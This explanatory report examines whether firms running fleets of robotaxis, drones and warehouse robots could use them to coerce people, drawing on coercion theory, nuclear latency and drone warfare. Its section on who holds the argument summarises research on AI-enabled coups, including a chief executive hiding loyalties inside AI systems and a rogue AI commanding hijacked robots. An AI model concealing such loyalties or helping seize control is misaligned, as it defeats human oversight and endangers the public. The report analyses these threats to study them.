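# Latent coercive capacity in corporate fleets of robots, drones and autonomous vehicles

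## Robot, drone and driverless-car fleets and who runs them

Latent coercive capacity is the ability to use assets that exist for another purpose to force people to comply. The assets here are commercial fleets of driverless taxis, delivery drones, warehouse robots and similar machines, which companies now run by the thousand. A fleet here means many machines of one kind that a single firm, the operator, directs through common software. A haulier with a thousand lorries needs a thousand drivers, any of whom can refuse to go, while driverless cars go where the operator's software sends them.

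How much this matters depends on how many such machines there are, where they are, and who can give them orders.

### Robotaxis

A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers. The leading American operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, put the fleet at 4,000 cars on 19 October 2026 and reported a plan to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027, funded partly by $5 billion of new debt. The plan comes from people familiar with it, not from a Waymo announcement, according to Stumpf in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, who adds an interim aim of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026. The interim figure deserves some doubt, because reaching it would mean doubling the fleet in ten weeks. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, gives a slightly higher range for the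 same week, 4,000 to 4,500 cars in 15 metropolitan areas, and lists ten countries in Waymo's expansion plans, including Canada and Japan.

Waymo's fleet size varies widely by city, so national totals are a poor guide to any one place. At the start of September, Waymo had more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix, and a few dozen each in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, according to a Bloomberg breakdown reproduced in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026).

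Tesla's fleet is harder to count. The best evidence is the Texas register of driverless vehicles, which had 1,507 Tesla entries and 1,321 Waymo entries on 17 November, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). Just over half of Tesla's were Cybercabs, two-seaters built without pedals or a steering wheel. Nine days later the register listed 1,107 Cybercabs, but riders had logged only 518 of them on the road, according to Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*. Riders will miss some working cars, but Waymo's figures also suggest that not every registered car is carrying passengers. Bloomberg's September figures for Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio total roughly 500 Waymo cars, well under half the number on the register eleven weeks later. Waymo's fleet may have grown in between, and some of the registered cars may work in other states, since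 the register does not record where a vehicle runs.

Distance driven is a better measure of the gap between the two firms. Tesla announced on 2 December that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, while Waymo has more than 200 million. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not make clear whether its total includes miles with a human supervisor. However, Tesla plans to expand its Berlin factory to build up to a million Cybercabs a year from 2029.

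Three Chinese companies run fleets of comparable size. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September 2026, up from the 1,975 it reported in August (Pony AI, 2026), and aims to have 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its third-quarter results, Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). WeRide had more than 2,300 robotaxis at the end of October, according to WeRide's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), and about 4,100 driverless vehicles in total, including buses and street sweepers.

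Baidu, the search company, runs the third service, Apollo Go. It published no fleet total with its third-quarter results. 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) points out that when Baidu reports that driverless rides in Shenzhen grew by about 170% in a quarter, outsiders therefore can't tell whether the cars got busier or Baidu added more of them. The fleet's size can still be roughly estimated from the distance it drove. Apollo Go covered about 34 million kilometres in the quarter, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*. Waymo's Californian cars, a little over 2,100 of them on Bloomberg's figures, covered about 54 million. If Baidu's cars each drive as far as Waymo's, it has roughly 1,300 of them, and more if they drive less. That fits with Baidu's statement in spring 2025 that it had passed 1,000.

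Zoox, which Amazon owns, is much smaller. Its December 2025 recall covered 332 vehicles, which have facing seats and also lack a steering wheel. Together, the six firms have perhaps 12,000 robotaxis, though it is quite uncertain how many are on the road on a given day.

### Drones, warehouse robots and humanoids

The largest robot fleet by far works in Amazon's warehouses. The company announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, with the fleet spread over more than 300 buildings. Most are low, wheeled machines that slide under a rack of goods and carry it to a worker. Amazon's robots outnumber all the world's robotaxis by roughly eighty to one, but nearly all of them would be useless on a street.

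Companies that deliver by drone tend to publish how many deliveries they make rather than how many aircraft they have. Because one aircraft can make many deliveries a day, the size of their fleets is hard to estimate. Zipline, which began by flying blood to Rwandan clinics in 2016, announced its two-millionth delivery in January 2026. That month Wing, which Alphabet owns, announced plans with Walmart for a network of more than 270 delivery sites by 2027. Amazon's drone service aims to deliver 500 million parcels a year by 2030, which would take a far larger fleet than any now flying.

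Knee-high wheeled robots carry groceries and takeaway meals along pavements at about walking pace. Starship Technologies, which started in Estonia, reported having more than 2,700 of them in October 2025, and the American firm Serve Robotics reported 2,000 that December.

Humanoids, robots with two arms and usually two legs, are the newest kind, and the kind with the widest gap between what companies have announced and the machines that exist. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree reported shipping more than 5,500 in 2025, many of them to laboratories and universities. Figure, an American start-up, has tested its robots in a BMW car plant, and Agility Robotics has deployed its Digit robot to move plastic crates in warehouses. Tesla plans to use its Optimus robot in its own factories before selling it widely. Figure and Agility have each described factories able to make 10,000 or more humanoids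 a year, but those figures are for production capacity, not robots in use.

The counts for drones and robots are up to a year and a half old, and the true numbers are probably higher by now.

| Firm | Machines | Count | Date | Source | Operates or sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Robotaxis | About 4,000 | October 2026 | DiMauro | Operates; takes bookings through Uber in some cities |
| Pony.ai | Robotaxis | 2,768 | September 2026 | Pony AI | Both |
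| WeRide | Robotaxis | Over 2,300 | October 2026 | WeRide | Operates in China; supplies partners abroad |
| Tesla | Robotaxis | 1,507 registered in Texas | November 2026 | IT之家 | Operates; also sells ordinary cars |
| Baidu Apollo Go | Robotaxis | Perhaps 1,300 or more | Third quarter of 2026 | Estimate from the distance in 杨 | Operates, with some partners abroad |
| Zoox | Robotaxis | 332 | December 2025 | Zoox's recall | Operates |
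| Amazon | Warehouse robots | 1 million | Mid-2025 | Amazon's announcement | Operates |
| Zipline | Delivery drones | Over 2 million deliveries; aircraft not stated | January 2026 | Zipline's announcement | Operates |
| Starship | Pavement robots | Over 2,700 | October 2025 | Starship's announcement | Operates |
| Serve Robotics | Pavement robots | 2,000 | December 2025 | Serve's announcement | Operates |
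| Unitree | Humanoids | Over 5,500 shipped | During 2025 | Unitree's announcement | Sells |

### Operators and sellers

The last column matters as much as the numbers because an operator decides where its machines go each day, while a seller leaves that decision to the buyer. Unitree's 5,500 humanoids belong to many different owners, and Unitree doesn't direct their daily work.

The line is less clear than that, because a modern machine often stays connected to its maker. Abroad, Pony.ai's partners buy the robotaxis and run the service, while Pony.ai collects a licence fee for its technology over the life of each vehicle (杨, 2026, *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%*). This arrangement is becoming a large part of the business. 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026) attributes the growth in the company's product revenue mainly to deliveries of complete robotaxis to such partners. Over 4,000 more cars may be supplied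 on these terms. 杨's article describes them as commitments by Uber and others, but Pony.ai's own filing, which is more reliable, mentions only agreements under negotiation.

Outside China, WeRide shares the work with local partners. It supplies the driving technology and remote support, and the partners pay for the cars and do the rest. About 600 of its robotaxis are in the Middle East. Control of those in Abu Dhabi is split, because the partner owns the cars but WeRide's software drives them and WeRide's staff help when they get stuck. Waymo shares less of the work, though its passengers in Austin and Atlanta book through Uber.

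Tesla operates its own robotaxis. It has also sold millions of ordinary cars to private owners, and it regularly sends those cars new software. No dispatcher directs them, but a firm that can change a machine's software has some control over it, even when someone else owns it.

### One trip through the four layers

A driverless-car fleet needs four layers of software and people, and a single journey uses all of them: the driving software in each car, central dispatch, remote assistance, and over-the-air updates.

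When a passenger in San Francisco requests a ride, Waymo's app first checks whether both ends of the trip lie inside the service area. The edge of that area is a geofence, a software boundary that keeps a machine inside or outside a zone. Nothing on the street marks it, and the firm can move it. Waymo was due to add nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five places within a single week in October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). California's regulator approved Waymo's expansion across 18 counties in August, but Waymo said it would open the new territory gradually, so for now the geofence confines its cars to a smaller area than the law allows.

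The request then goes to the central dispatch system, which picks a car that is near enough and has enough charge, and sends it an address. Dispatch also moves cars without passengers to places where it predicts demand, or back to a depot. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, from the regulator's data, that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in the state had no rider aboard in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1% the quarter before. The data do not show why.

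Dispatch sets the destination, but once the passenger is inside, software on board does the driving. Cameras, radar and laser sensors feed a computer in the car, which works out what is around it and what those things are likely to do next, then steers and brakes accordingly. The computer does this many times a second, without relying on a distant server, because waiting for a reply before braking would be dangerous.

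Halfway home, the car reaches a road crew that has coned off one lane and is waving traffic into the oncoming lane. Its software can't determine how to proceed, so the car stops and requests remote assistance, in which a distant worker answers a machine's queries or suggests a path, usually without steering it. The worker looks through the car's cameras and confirms that the oncoming lane is open, or draws a path around the cones. The car checks the suggestion against its sensor data and drives on.

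Hubbard counts 161,824 remote assistance stops in California over the quarter, about 4 for every 100 rides. The rate stayed flat from one quarter to the next, at 4.9 per 1,000 miles, which suggests that the need for human help grows in proportion to the miles driven. If that held, a fleet of 20,000 cars, each driving as much as the Californian ones do now, would need help about 17,000 times a day, though better software may well lower the rate. A later section covers how many people provide this help and what they can order a car to do.

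After the passenger gets out, dispatch sends the empty car to a depot to charge. There it may receive an over-the-air update, which is new software that the firm sends to a machine wirelessly. The update might enable the car to recognize a road crew's hand signals, or shift the geofence a few miles south. Updates have a wider reach than the other three layers. A dispatcher's instruction or a remote worker's answer affects one car, but an update can change how every car in the fleet behaves from the next morning on.

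Other fleets have much the same structure. A central system plans a delivery drone's route, the drone flies itself, and a human supervisor may watch many aircraft at once. Amazon's warehouse robots depend more on central control. When Amazon announced its millionth robot, it also announced DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates the robots' movements across a building, and expected it to cut their travel time by a tenth. A humanoid robot that a customer has bought outright may have no dispatch layer, but it usually still receives updates from its maker.

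The layers can also fail together. Baidu had to suspend its whole service in Wuhan in late March 2026 after an unintended breakdown in which many of its cars stopped abnormally. Could a firm that controls such a fleet deliberately use it to coerce people through violence, obstruction or surveillance? If it tried, would anyone notice in time, and could the fleet hold out long enough for the firm to gain anything?

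## What it means for a fleet to have latent coercive capacity

When Baidu's cars stalled across Wuhan, they blocked traffic, but nobody was using them to get anything. If a firm stopped its cars in the same places and offered to move them once the city dropped a fine, it would be coercing the city, or trying to. The demand is the only difference between the two cases. The main difficulty in defining latent coercive capacity is deciding which demands count and what a firm must be able to do to back them up.

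### Coercion

In *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished taking something by brute force from using the power to hurt to make someone hand it over. To take a hill by brute force, an army only has to be stronger than the defenders, whatever they want or fear. The power to hurt works through the victim's choices. The victim has to expect the harm, know what would prevent it, believe that giving in will prevent it, and find giving in less bad than the harm. Unlike brute force, which succeeds by being used, a threat succeeds best when nobody has to carry it out. Schelling's term for what moves the victim is "latent violence", violence that the other side is still holding back.

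Brute force can only achieve what needs no cooperation. A firm could use its cars to close a road by force, but to get a law repealed it needs legislators to vote, so it has to threaten or persuade them.

The same act can also be a threat to one person and a nuisance to another. Schelling's example is the bombing of London in 1940. It terrorised residents, but Churchill could treat it as a cause of lost working hours. If robotaxis blocked the roads, commuters might be frightened while the government treated the blockade as a matter of towing vehicles.

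Philosophers have argued mostly about when a threat coerces. The modern debate began with a 1969 article by Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his conditions. P coerces Q into not doing A if and only if P aims to stop Q from doing A, P tells Q that P will respond to A with a consequence that makes doing A less attractive than not doing it, Q finds this credible, and Q refrains from A at least partly to avoid that consequence. By this test, a robber who ties up a shopkeeper and empties the till has not coerced anyone, because the shopkeeper did not make a decision.

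Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, objects that Nozick's account describes a symptom. Threats work because one party has created or exploited a large difference in power, and that party can also use its power directly, by grabbing people or locking them up. Anderson therefore treats direct constraint as a central case of coercion. This is the better starting point for fleets because outsiders can study in advance what a firm is able to do to people, whereas Nozick's conditions depend on what people were thinking when they gave in.

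Coercion here means getting someone to comply by threatening or imposing harm, obstruction or loss. This includes obstruction that leaves the target no choice. It excludes destruction that isn't meant to influence anyone's behavior.

Threatened losses are common in ordinary business, which makes it hard to define coercion by them. Few people would call it coercion when a power company cuts off customers who don't pay. The usual solution is to compare a proposal with a baseline. A threat proposes to make someone worse off than the baseline, and an offer does not. But the result can depend on which baseline is used. Nozick gave the example of a slave owner who beats a slave regularly and one day promises to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. The promise is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick used the baseline the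 slave would prefer, and so called it a threat.

In his 1987 book, the standard work on coercion, Alan Wertheimer argues that a threat coerces people if it would leave them worse off than they morally ought to be and they have no reasonable choice but to give in. This is a sensible test for deciding which losses count as coercive. Harm and obstruction don't need it, because police who box in a suspect's car with robotaxis are coercing the suspect, however good their reasons.

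According to Kiener's *Coercion*, most theorists think that coercion occurs only if the victim gives in, though many who are not concerned with consent or blame treat it as a technique that can fail. The difference matters a great deal when assessing a *capacity* to coerce. Any firm with a thousand cars in a city could obstruct it for an hour, but whether the firm could make the city give in depends on how the city responds, which can't be determined by inspecting the cars.

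### Latency

The term "latent" comes from nuclear policy. *Leveraging Latency* (Volpe, 2023) defines nuclear latency as "the technical capacity to build the bomb". Japan, a common example, has no nuclear weapons but has signalled that it could soon begin making them if a North Korean missile landed on its soil, according to *Influence Without Arms* (NSI, 2025), a summary of a talk by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann. A review of Fuhrmann's book from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) lists thirteen countries that reached partial latency and ten that reached full latency, in addition to ten that went on to arm themselves.

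A state can use its ability to build a nuclear weapon to win concessions without building one. In 1973 the Spanish government gave Henry Kissinger, then the American secretary of state, a study indicating that Spain could build a bomb quickly. Fuhrmann, writing in War on the Rocks, calls this tactic deterrence by proliferation. The state threatens to acquire the weapon, not necessarily to use it, and the threat works if the other side would rather make concessions than let the state acquire it.

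More capacity doesn't always bring more leverage, however. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe, 2017) describes nuclear latency as a continuum with a "sweet spot" for bargaining somewhere in the middle. This is because a state has to convince others both that it could build the bomb and that it will refrain if it gets its way, as New Books Network's *Tristan A. Volpe, "Leveraging Latency"* summarises it. With too much capacity, the promise to refrain stops being believable.

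Fleets look badly placed on that continuum. A firm that has called off a blockade still has the cars and could use the same software to send them back the next morning. A government would therefore gain very little by giving in, and it would know this beforehand.

The nuclear comparison does not hold for hardware. Japan would have to build a bomb, whereas a robotaxi can already block a road and a camera drone can already film someone's garden. Those uses require only a decision and some instructions. For many machines, violence would also require new equipment and people who know how to fit it. Convertibility is how easily a civilian machine can be put to coercive use, measured by the time, money, hardware and skill required. The same machine can be highly convertible for obstruction and barely convertible for violence, so a single rating for "robotaxis" or "drones" would be misleading.

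Ford (2024), in *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents*, thinks latency is real but finds the concept "slippery". It is even harder to pin down for cars. A haulier could block a motorway, and anyone with a kitchen knife could threaten a neighbour. If such abilities were enough, everybody would have latent coercive capacity and the term would be useless. The term is useful where conversion is easy, there are many machines, and few people have to agree. This excludes the person with the knife, who has no fleet, and the haulier, whose drivers can refuse.

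### Owner misuse, hijacking, commandeering and malfunction

Owner misuse is coercive use of a fleet on the orders of people who lawfully control it. The word "owner" is slightly loose, because control matters more than legal ownership. Where two companies share control, as with WeRide's robotaxis in Abu Dhabi, either might be able to misuse the cars.

In a hijacking, outsiders seize control and the firm is one of the victims. An employee who diverts the cars without authority is more like a hijacker than an owner, but has inside access. In commandeering, a government takes over private machines for its own purposes. The state then does any coercing, and the remedies lie more in constitutional law than in company law. Kiener notes that almost all theorists assume coercion comes from a person or a group and not from circumstances alone. A malfunction such as the Wuhan breakdown therefore doesn't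 qualify, because it has no coercer.

A bystander may find it hard to tell whether a hijacker or the owner is directing a fleet, but different safeguards work against each. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, suggests that robots might accept wireless signals only from authorised sources, and take software updates only by cable at authorised charging stations. Either rule would obstruct a hijacker, but would do little about the firm itself, which is likely to be the authorised source and to run the charging stations. The paper also suggests limiting a robot's speed, range of motion and strength. This would help against both hijackers and owners, provided that the limits are physical, because an owner can rewrite limits that exist only in software.

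### Three invented cases

Suppose a parliament is about to vote on a bill to cap the size of robotaxi fleets. The evening before, the largest operator parks two hundred empty cars nose to tail across the building's exits and says they will leave when the government withdraws the bill. This is attempted coercion on any of the accounts above. If the firm had said nothing and blocked the entrances on the day, so that members couldn't get in to vote, Nozick's conditions would not be met, because the firm made no threat and nobody gave in. Anderson's account would still cover it. The capacity is also latent, because the operator can use the cars this way by changing their destinations, without modifying the hardware.

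Whether the blockade would work is much less clear. Wertheimer's second test is whether the members have a reasonable alternative to giving in, and they do, because they can climb over the cars and walk home. The empty cars do give the firm one advantage, which Schelling anticipated in a remark about traffic. Drivers who push into a junction threaten each other with a crash, and they rely on the other driver's fear of injury. Schelling wrote that such a threat "will not work against an unmanned vehicle". A police officer who could frighten a lorry driver into moving has nobody to frighten in an empty taxi, although the officer's superiors can still threaten the firm's executives, who have money and liberty to lose.

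In the second case, a journalist writes about a drone company's accident record, and the company's delivery drones start to follow her. Vermeer and colleagues include stalking by drone among their examples of intimidation, but intimidation isn't always coercion. If she never notices the drones, the company is watching her without coercing her, because a harm she doesn't expect can't affect what she does. If she notices them but doesn't know what would make them stop, the company is harassing her. It begins to coerce her, even without stating a threat, when she can see a pattern, for instance that the drones come on the days after she publishes and stay away when she doesn't. This is difficult in practice because the flights have to look deliberate to her but innocent to a court.

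The company could also use the drones' footage to coerce. Kiener explains that, on some moral accounts, even threatening a lawful act can be coercive if the threat is improperly tied to a demand, as when a blackmailer threatens to report a real crime. If the drones film the journalist with a lover and the company offers to keep quiet if she does too, it is coercing her on these accounts, even where it could legally publish the pictures.

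The third firm announces that it will withdraw from a city unless the council repeals a new fee on each driverless trip. By then some residents have sold their cars. On Wertheimer's approach this is hard bargaining rather than coercion, because a firm has no general duty to serve a city and so its withdrawal wouldn't leave anyone worse off than they ought to be. The ethics handout *Coercion* (2026) reports a similar point from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before but is only making them a poorer offer.

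The opposing intuition comes from Nozick's case of a drug dealer who threatens to cut off a regular customer unless he beats someone up. Anderson lists it among the proposals that philosophers routinely judge coercive, although hardly anybody thinks the customer has a right to the drugs. One difference is that the dealer demands a crime, while the taxi firm demands a lower fee. But the dealer's power comes from the customer's dependence, and a city can come to depend on a taxi firm too.

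How the dependence arose seems important. David Zimmerman, whose argument is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagines an employer who offers islanders starvation wages while preventing them from building boats. He holds that the offer is coercive because the employer is keeping them from something better. A robotaxi firm that had bought up the local taxi companies and shut them down would resemble that employer, and its threat to leave would look worse for that reason. A threat to break a contract to carry disabled passengers would also look worse.

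Withdrawing a service is therefore not coercive in itself, though it can become so. Even then, the firm has not converted its machines to another use. Its power comes from people's need for the service, and a water company has more of that power than any taxi firm. Real withdrawals of service are therefore a comparison for latent coercive capacity, not an example of it.

### The argument in five premises

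The worry about fleets depends on five premises:

1. Convertibility: the machines can hurt, obstruct or watch people with little change.
2. Central command: a few people can direct them all.
3. Concealment: preparations would go unnoticed.
4. Endurance: the fleet could hold out against police, army and regulators.
5. Payoff: the threat would win what lawful means could not win more cheaply.

If all five conditions hold, a firm could coerce a government with its fleet and might have reason to. Convertibility and central command are enough for a firm to make a serious attempt, but the attempt fails without endurance. A firm would have no good reason to try without a payoff, though it might try anyway.

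An argument like this is at most as strong as its weakest premise, and usually weaker. If five premises were independent and each had an even chance of being true, all five would be true about one time in thirty-two. The premises here are not independent, though. For example, a fleet that takes the authorities by surprise needs to hold out for less time. But concealment and payoff conflict, because the firm has to reveal its threat to the people it wants to influence while keeping its preparations secret.

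A company also needs less capacity to coerce a smaller target. To intimidate one journalist, it needs a few drones and a few willing staff, and it doesn't have to resist an army. Evidence against the argument as it applies to governments may therefore not reduce the risk to individuals.

### Who holds versions of the argument

RAND's paper is mainly about hijacking. Vermeer and colleagues fear that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile state, a criminal group or a rogue AI. They come closest to discussing misuse by owners when they consider Chinese manufacturers that might dominate the American market, but their concern there is that a foreign state would exploit that dominance, not that a company would act for itself. They also think the benefits of robots outweigh the risks in most settings.

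*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group could take over a country using AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas like weapons design and strategy. It considers company executives as possible coup leaders, alongside heads of state and generals. Most of the routes it describes use the state's own automated forces. In another, a "rapid, secret build-out", the group makes its own automated forces.

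RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological change, makes the boldest claim about conversion in *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* (2026). It argues that a country with enough working robots already has a reserve army. The argument is about nations, and the article mentions the seizure of privately owned robots only as one of several concerns.

| Premise | Vermeer and colleagues | Davidson and colleagues | RethinkX |
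|---|---|---|---|
| Convertibility | Assert it, through scenarios | Argue that future robot-run industry could switch to making weapons | Asserts it, then qualifies it |
| Central command | Argue for it in the case of hijackers | Argue for it at length | Assumes it, for a nation |
| Concealment | Suggest it, for hijacked robots | Reject it for today, argue for it under advanced AI | Leaves it out |
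| Endurance | Suggest it from the number of robots | Argue for it from past coups | Suggests it from the number of robots |
| Payoff | Leave out the comparison with lawful means | Assume that control of a state is worth having | Leaves it out |

RethinkX says that a robot workforce could switch to security and military roles in an afternoon. Later in the same article, it concedes that combat would still require weapons, hardening and secure command systems, which would take much longer to add. It also cites the American car plants that turned to making tanks and aircraft in the Second World War. Those plants built new equipment rather than converting cars already on the road, so the example is little evidence that a robotaxi operator could convert its existing fleet.

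Vermeer and colleagues are more careful, and distinguish between general-purpose and specialised machines. A hijacked humanoid with capable hands could do many more kinds of harm than a hijacked robot vacuum cleaner. Today's large fleets are nearly all specialised, so this distinction weakens the premise for now, at least for violence. It matters less for obstruction. In one of the RAND scenarios, driverless vehicles block the highways around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while other machines carry explosives to the fuel tanks, and the blocking needs no special abilities.

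Davidson and colleagues make the best case that central command matters, because they explain what would be new about it. Even dictators have depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and machines that obey one person remove that check. Davidson and colleagues add that a chief executive might hide such loyalties inside AI systems that appear to serve others. Vermeer and colleagues argue that an attacker can gain similar control over many robots if they all share one flaw.

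Davidson and colleagues are most sceptical that anyone could conceal a private army today. Building one takes many people a long time, they say, and the authorities would notice and shut it down long before it could challenge a national military. They expect this to change once AI can design weapons and robots can make them without human workers. In their example, a government wants to break up a company with a vast base of factories and general-purpose robots, and the chief executive orders the robots to make tiny drones that attack officials. The civilian robots in this example only make the weapons, whereas the robots in an existing fleet could be used as weapons themselves. Thousands of robotaxis are on the streets lawfully and in full view, so a firm would have to hide only a change in their instructions, which makes the authorities' ability to spot a private army less reassuring.

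In an April 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Davidson described a more open path that is closer to nuclear latency. A company builds its industry with public approval, insists that its machines are "just general purpose robots", and becomes able to switch to military production within a few months. The threat of switching might then be enough. Davidson acknowledged knowing of no private group that had ever developed a new technology and used it to seize a country.

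The case for endurance rests largely on numbers. Vermeer and colleagues warn that robots will leave officials "vastly outnumbered", and support this by comparing worldwide totals of robots and AI users with the American federal workforce, civilian and military. Such counts are a poor guide to who would win, because they set worldwide totals against one country's officials, leave out state and local police, and include many robots that can't leave a warehouse.

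Davidson and colleagues point out that some coups have needed very few people, such as 60 troops in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and 10 soldiers in Ghana in 1981. Those plotters came from the national army, and the rest of the army stood aside. An army might do so because it hesitates to fire on fellow soldiers, or because it is waiting to see who wins. It's hard to see why it would hesitate to fire on a company's machines. Davidson suggested to 80,000 Hours that perhaps 10,000 drones could be enough, which is fewer than the number of robotaxis now in service worldwide. But the estimate is for drones controlled by AI that is also very good at political strategy, and Davidson offered it as a guess, without a calculation.

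None of the three compares coercion with what a firm could get by lobbying, going to court or moving elsewhere. In a footnote on routes they chose not to analyse, Davidson and colleagues mention that a company with a monopoly on advanced AI might outgrow the state by legally buying most of a country's resources. A company that could afford to build the army in their illustration might therefore not need it.

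## Turning commercial drones into weapons

The best evidence for the first premise, convertibility, comes from drones. Armed groups have been killing people with shop-bought drones for ten years, and in Ukraine drones now cause most battlefield casualties. But the users so far have been armies, secret services, insurgents and gangs, who already had explosives and people willing to use them. A delivery company normally has neither, so it matters in each case what the attackers needed besides the drones.

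### Islamic State around Mosul

In October 2016 a bomb hidden inside an Islamic State drone killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. By January the group was releasing videos of small bombs falling from modified quadcopters, the four-rotor drones that hobbyists and wedding photographers buy. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018), a study from the American military academy at West Point, puts the peak of the bombings in spring 2017, during the battle for Mosul, when the group carried out between 60 and more than 100 a month across Iraq and Syria. An American general recalled a day when 70 drones flew and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped, because the troops had only small arms to fire back with.

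The drones killed few people. Military officials put the total at more than a dozen, and the group seems to have kept up its peak pace of attacks for several months, so there were perhaps twenty attacks for every death. The drones wounded many more people. Rassler writes of dozens, but a surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that one hospital was receiving at least ten drone casualties a day, which would add up to more than a hundred in two weeks. Even more people lived in fear of the drones, and a coercer could exploit that fear. One resident said, "You can't leave the house without checking the sky every single second."

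Islamic State spent at least a year preparing. Forms from 2015 that Iraqi forces later found in Mosul show that the group trained pilots, checked each aircraft before and after flight, and recorded how missions went. It bought drones and components from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries, partly through front companies that two brothers ran in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain. Above all, it held territory, which gave it factories, machine tools and captured explosives. The coalition tried to make Mosul a no-fly zone for commercial drones, but the group reportedly got around the restriction.

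Stratfor's *Beyond the Buzz* (2017) judged that the technique would be hard to repeat outside Islamic State's core territory. That was about right for Islamic State itself. Reported sightings of its drones fell to seven in September 2017, after it had lost Mosul. The forecast has proved less accurate for armed groups in general.

### Insurgents, gangs and a contractor

In August 2025 a drone attack destroyed a police helicopter in Antioquia, Colombia, and killed at least twelve officers. The government blamed a dissident faction of the FARC, the guerrilla army that made peace in 2016. That December an attack with drones and explosives killed seven soldiers at a base in northern Colombia, and officials blamed the ELN, another guerrilla group. Colombian guerrillas have made their own bombs and landmines for decades, and drones gave them a new way to deliver explosives.

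An attack in Tijuana, Mexico, in October 2025 was closer to coercion. Drones dropped explosives on a state prosecutor's building, damaging vehicles but injuring nobody. The most likely purpose was to frighten the investigators who worked there.

Haiti is the closest there is to a corporate case. From March 2025 the government used explosive drones to attack gangs in the capital, with help from Vectus Global, a company run by Erik Prince, founder of the security firm Blackwater. One strike that September reportedly killed eight children. A private company can evidently help to run armed drones over a city. But Vectus was working for the state, which wanted the attacks and could authorise the explosives. A firm acting against a government would not have that support.

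### Ukraine

Estimates of how many drones Ukraine made in 2025 differ. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army's research centre, states that more than 500 Ukrainian companies made 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones that year. The pilot of an FPV drone sees through its camera and usually crashes it into the target. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, puts Ukraine's output closer to 3 million, and Russia's at around 2 million. The lower Ukrainian figure fits better with Molloy's own estimate of use in 2025, an average of more than 200,000 drones a month, or about 2.4 million over the year.

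Production has since grown. In July 2026, Zakharchenko (2026) reported in *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production* that 6 to 7 million FPV drones were expected for the year. That month President Zelensky said Ukraine produced 10 million drones a year, with a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). In October, Powers (2026) reported in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* that deliveries to the ministry had risen almost 3.7 times compared with the same period of 2025.

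The Russian and Ukrainian armies lose drones at a rate no company could sustain. In 2023 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 a month (Forces News, *Ukraine losing 10,000 UAV drones a month as it battles Russia*). That August, a Ukrainian official gave a much lower figure of 40 to 45 a day, which covered only reconnaissance drones (Business Insider, 2023, *Russia and Ukraine are filling the sky with drones*). In August 2026, Ukraine downed 24,000 Russian copter drones (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine downed a record 24,000 Russian copter drones in August*).

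Drones inflict about 80% of battlefield casualties, according to Molloy's figures. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s drones have inflicted over 300,000 russian casualties* (2026) reports that drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between 1 January and 25 October 2026, with between 26,000 and 34,000 casualties in each full month. This is Ukraine's own count of its enemy's losses. The ministry has video of every hit, which a state agency verifies, but units earn points for verified hits and exchange them for equipment, so they have a reason to claim as many as they can.

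At the 2025 rate of use, 30,000 casualties a month would mean six or seven drones per casualty. The true ratio is probably higher, since Ukraine has many more drones this year, though some scout, carry supplies or attack vehicles. Long-range drones fare worse. Euromaidan Press' *Only 10% of Ukraine's deep strikes hit their targets* (2025) reports a December 2025 RUSI estimate that Ukraine has to send 100 to 150 of them, at up to $80,000 each, for ten to get through. Ukraine intercepted 92% of Russia's long-range attack drones in May 2026, according to Molloy. Both countries have spent years building defences against drones. Few cities at peace have any, so a first attack there would probably be more effective than these rates suggest.

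These numbers are less informative about conversion than they seem. A soldier told Molloy that a childhood hobby had become a main way of destroying infantry and equipment, and early in the war that was often literally true. Since then Ukraine has replaced many Chinese commercial drones with its own, and most FPV drones are now built as weapons. The army has created specialist drone jobs and a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces. Reconnaissance drones find targets for the others, and drones of all kinds supply 86% of the targeting data that commanders receive. Jamming and countermeasures change from week to week, so a design that works now may be useless within months.

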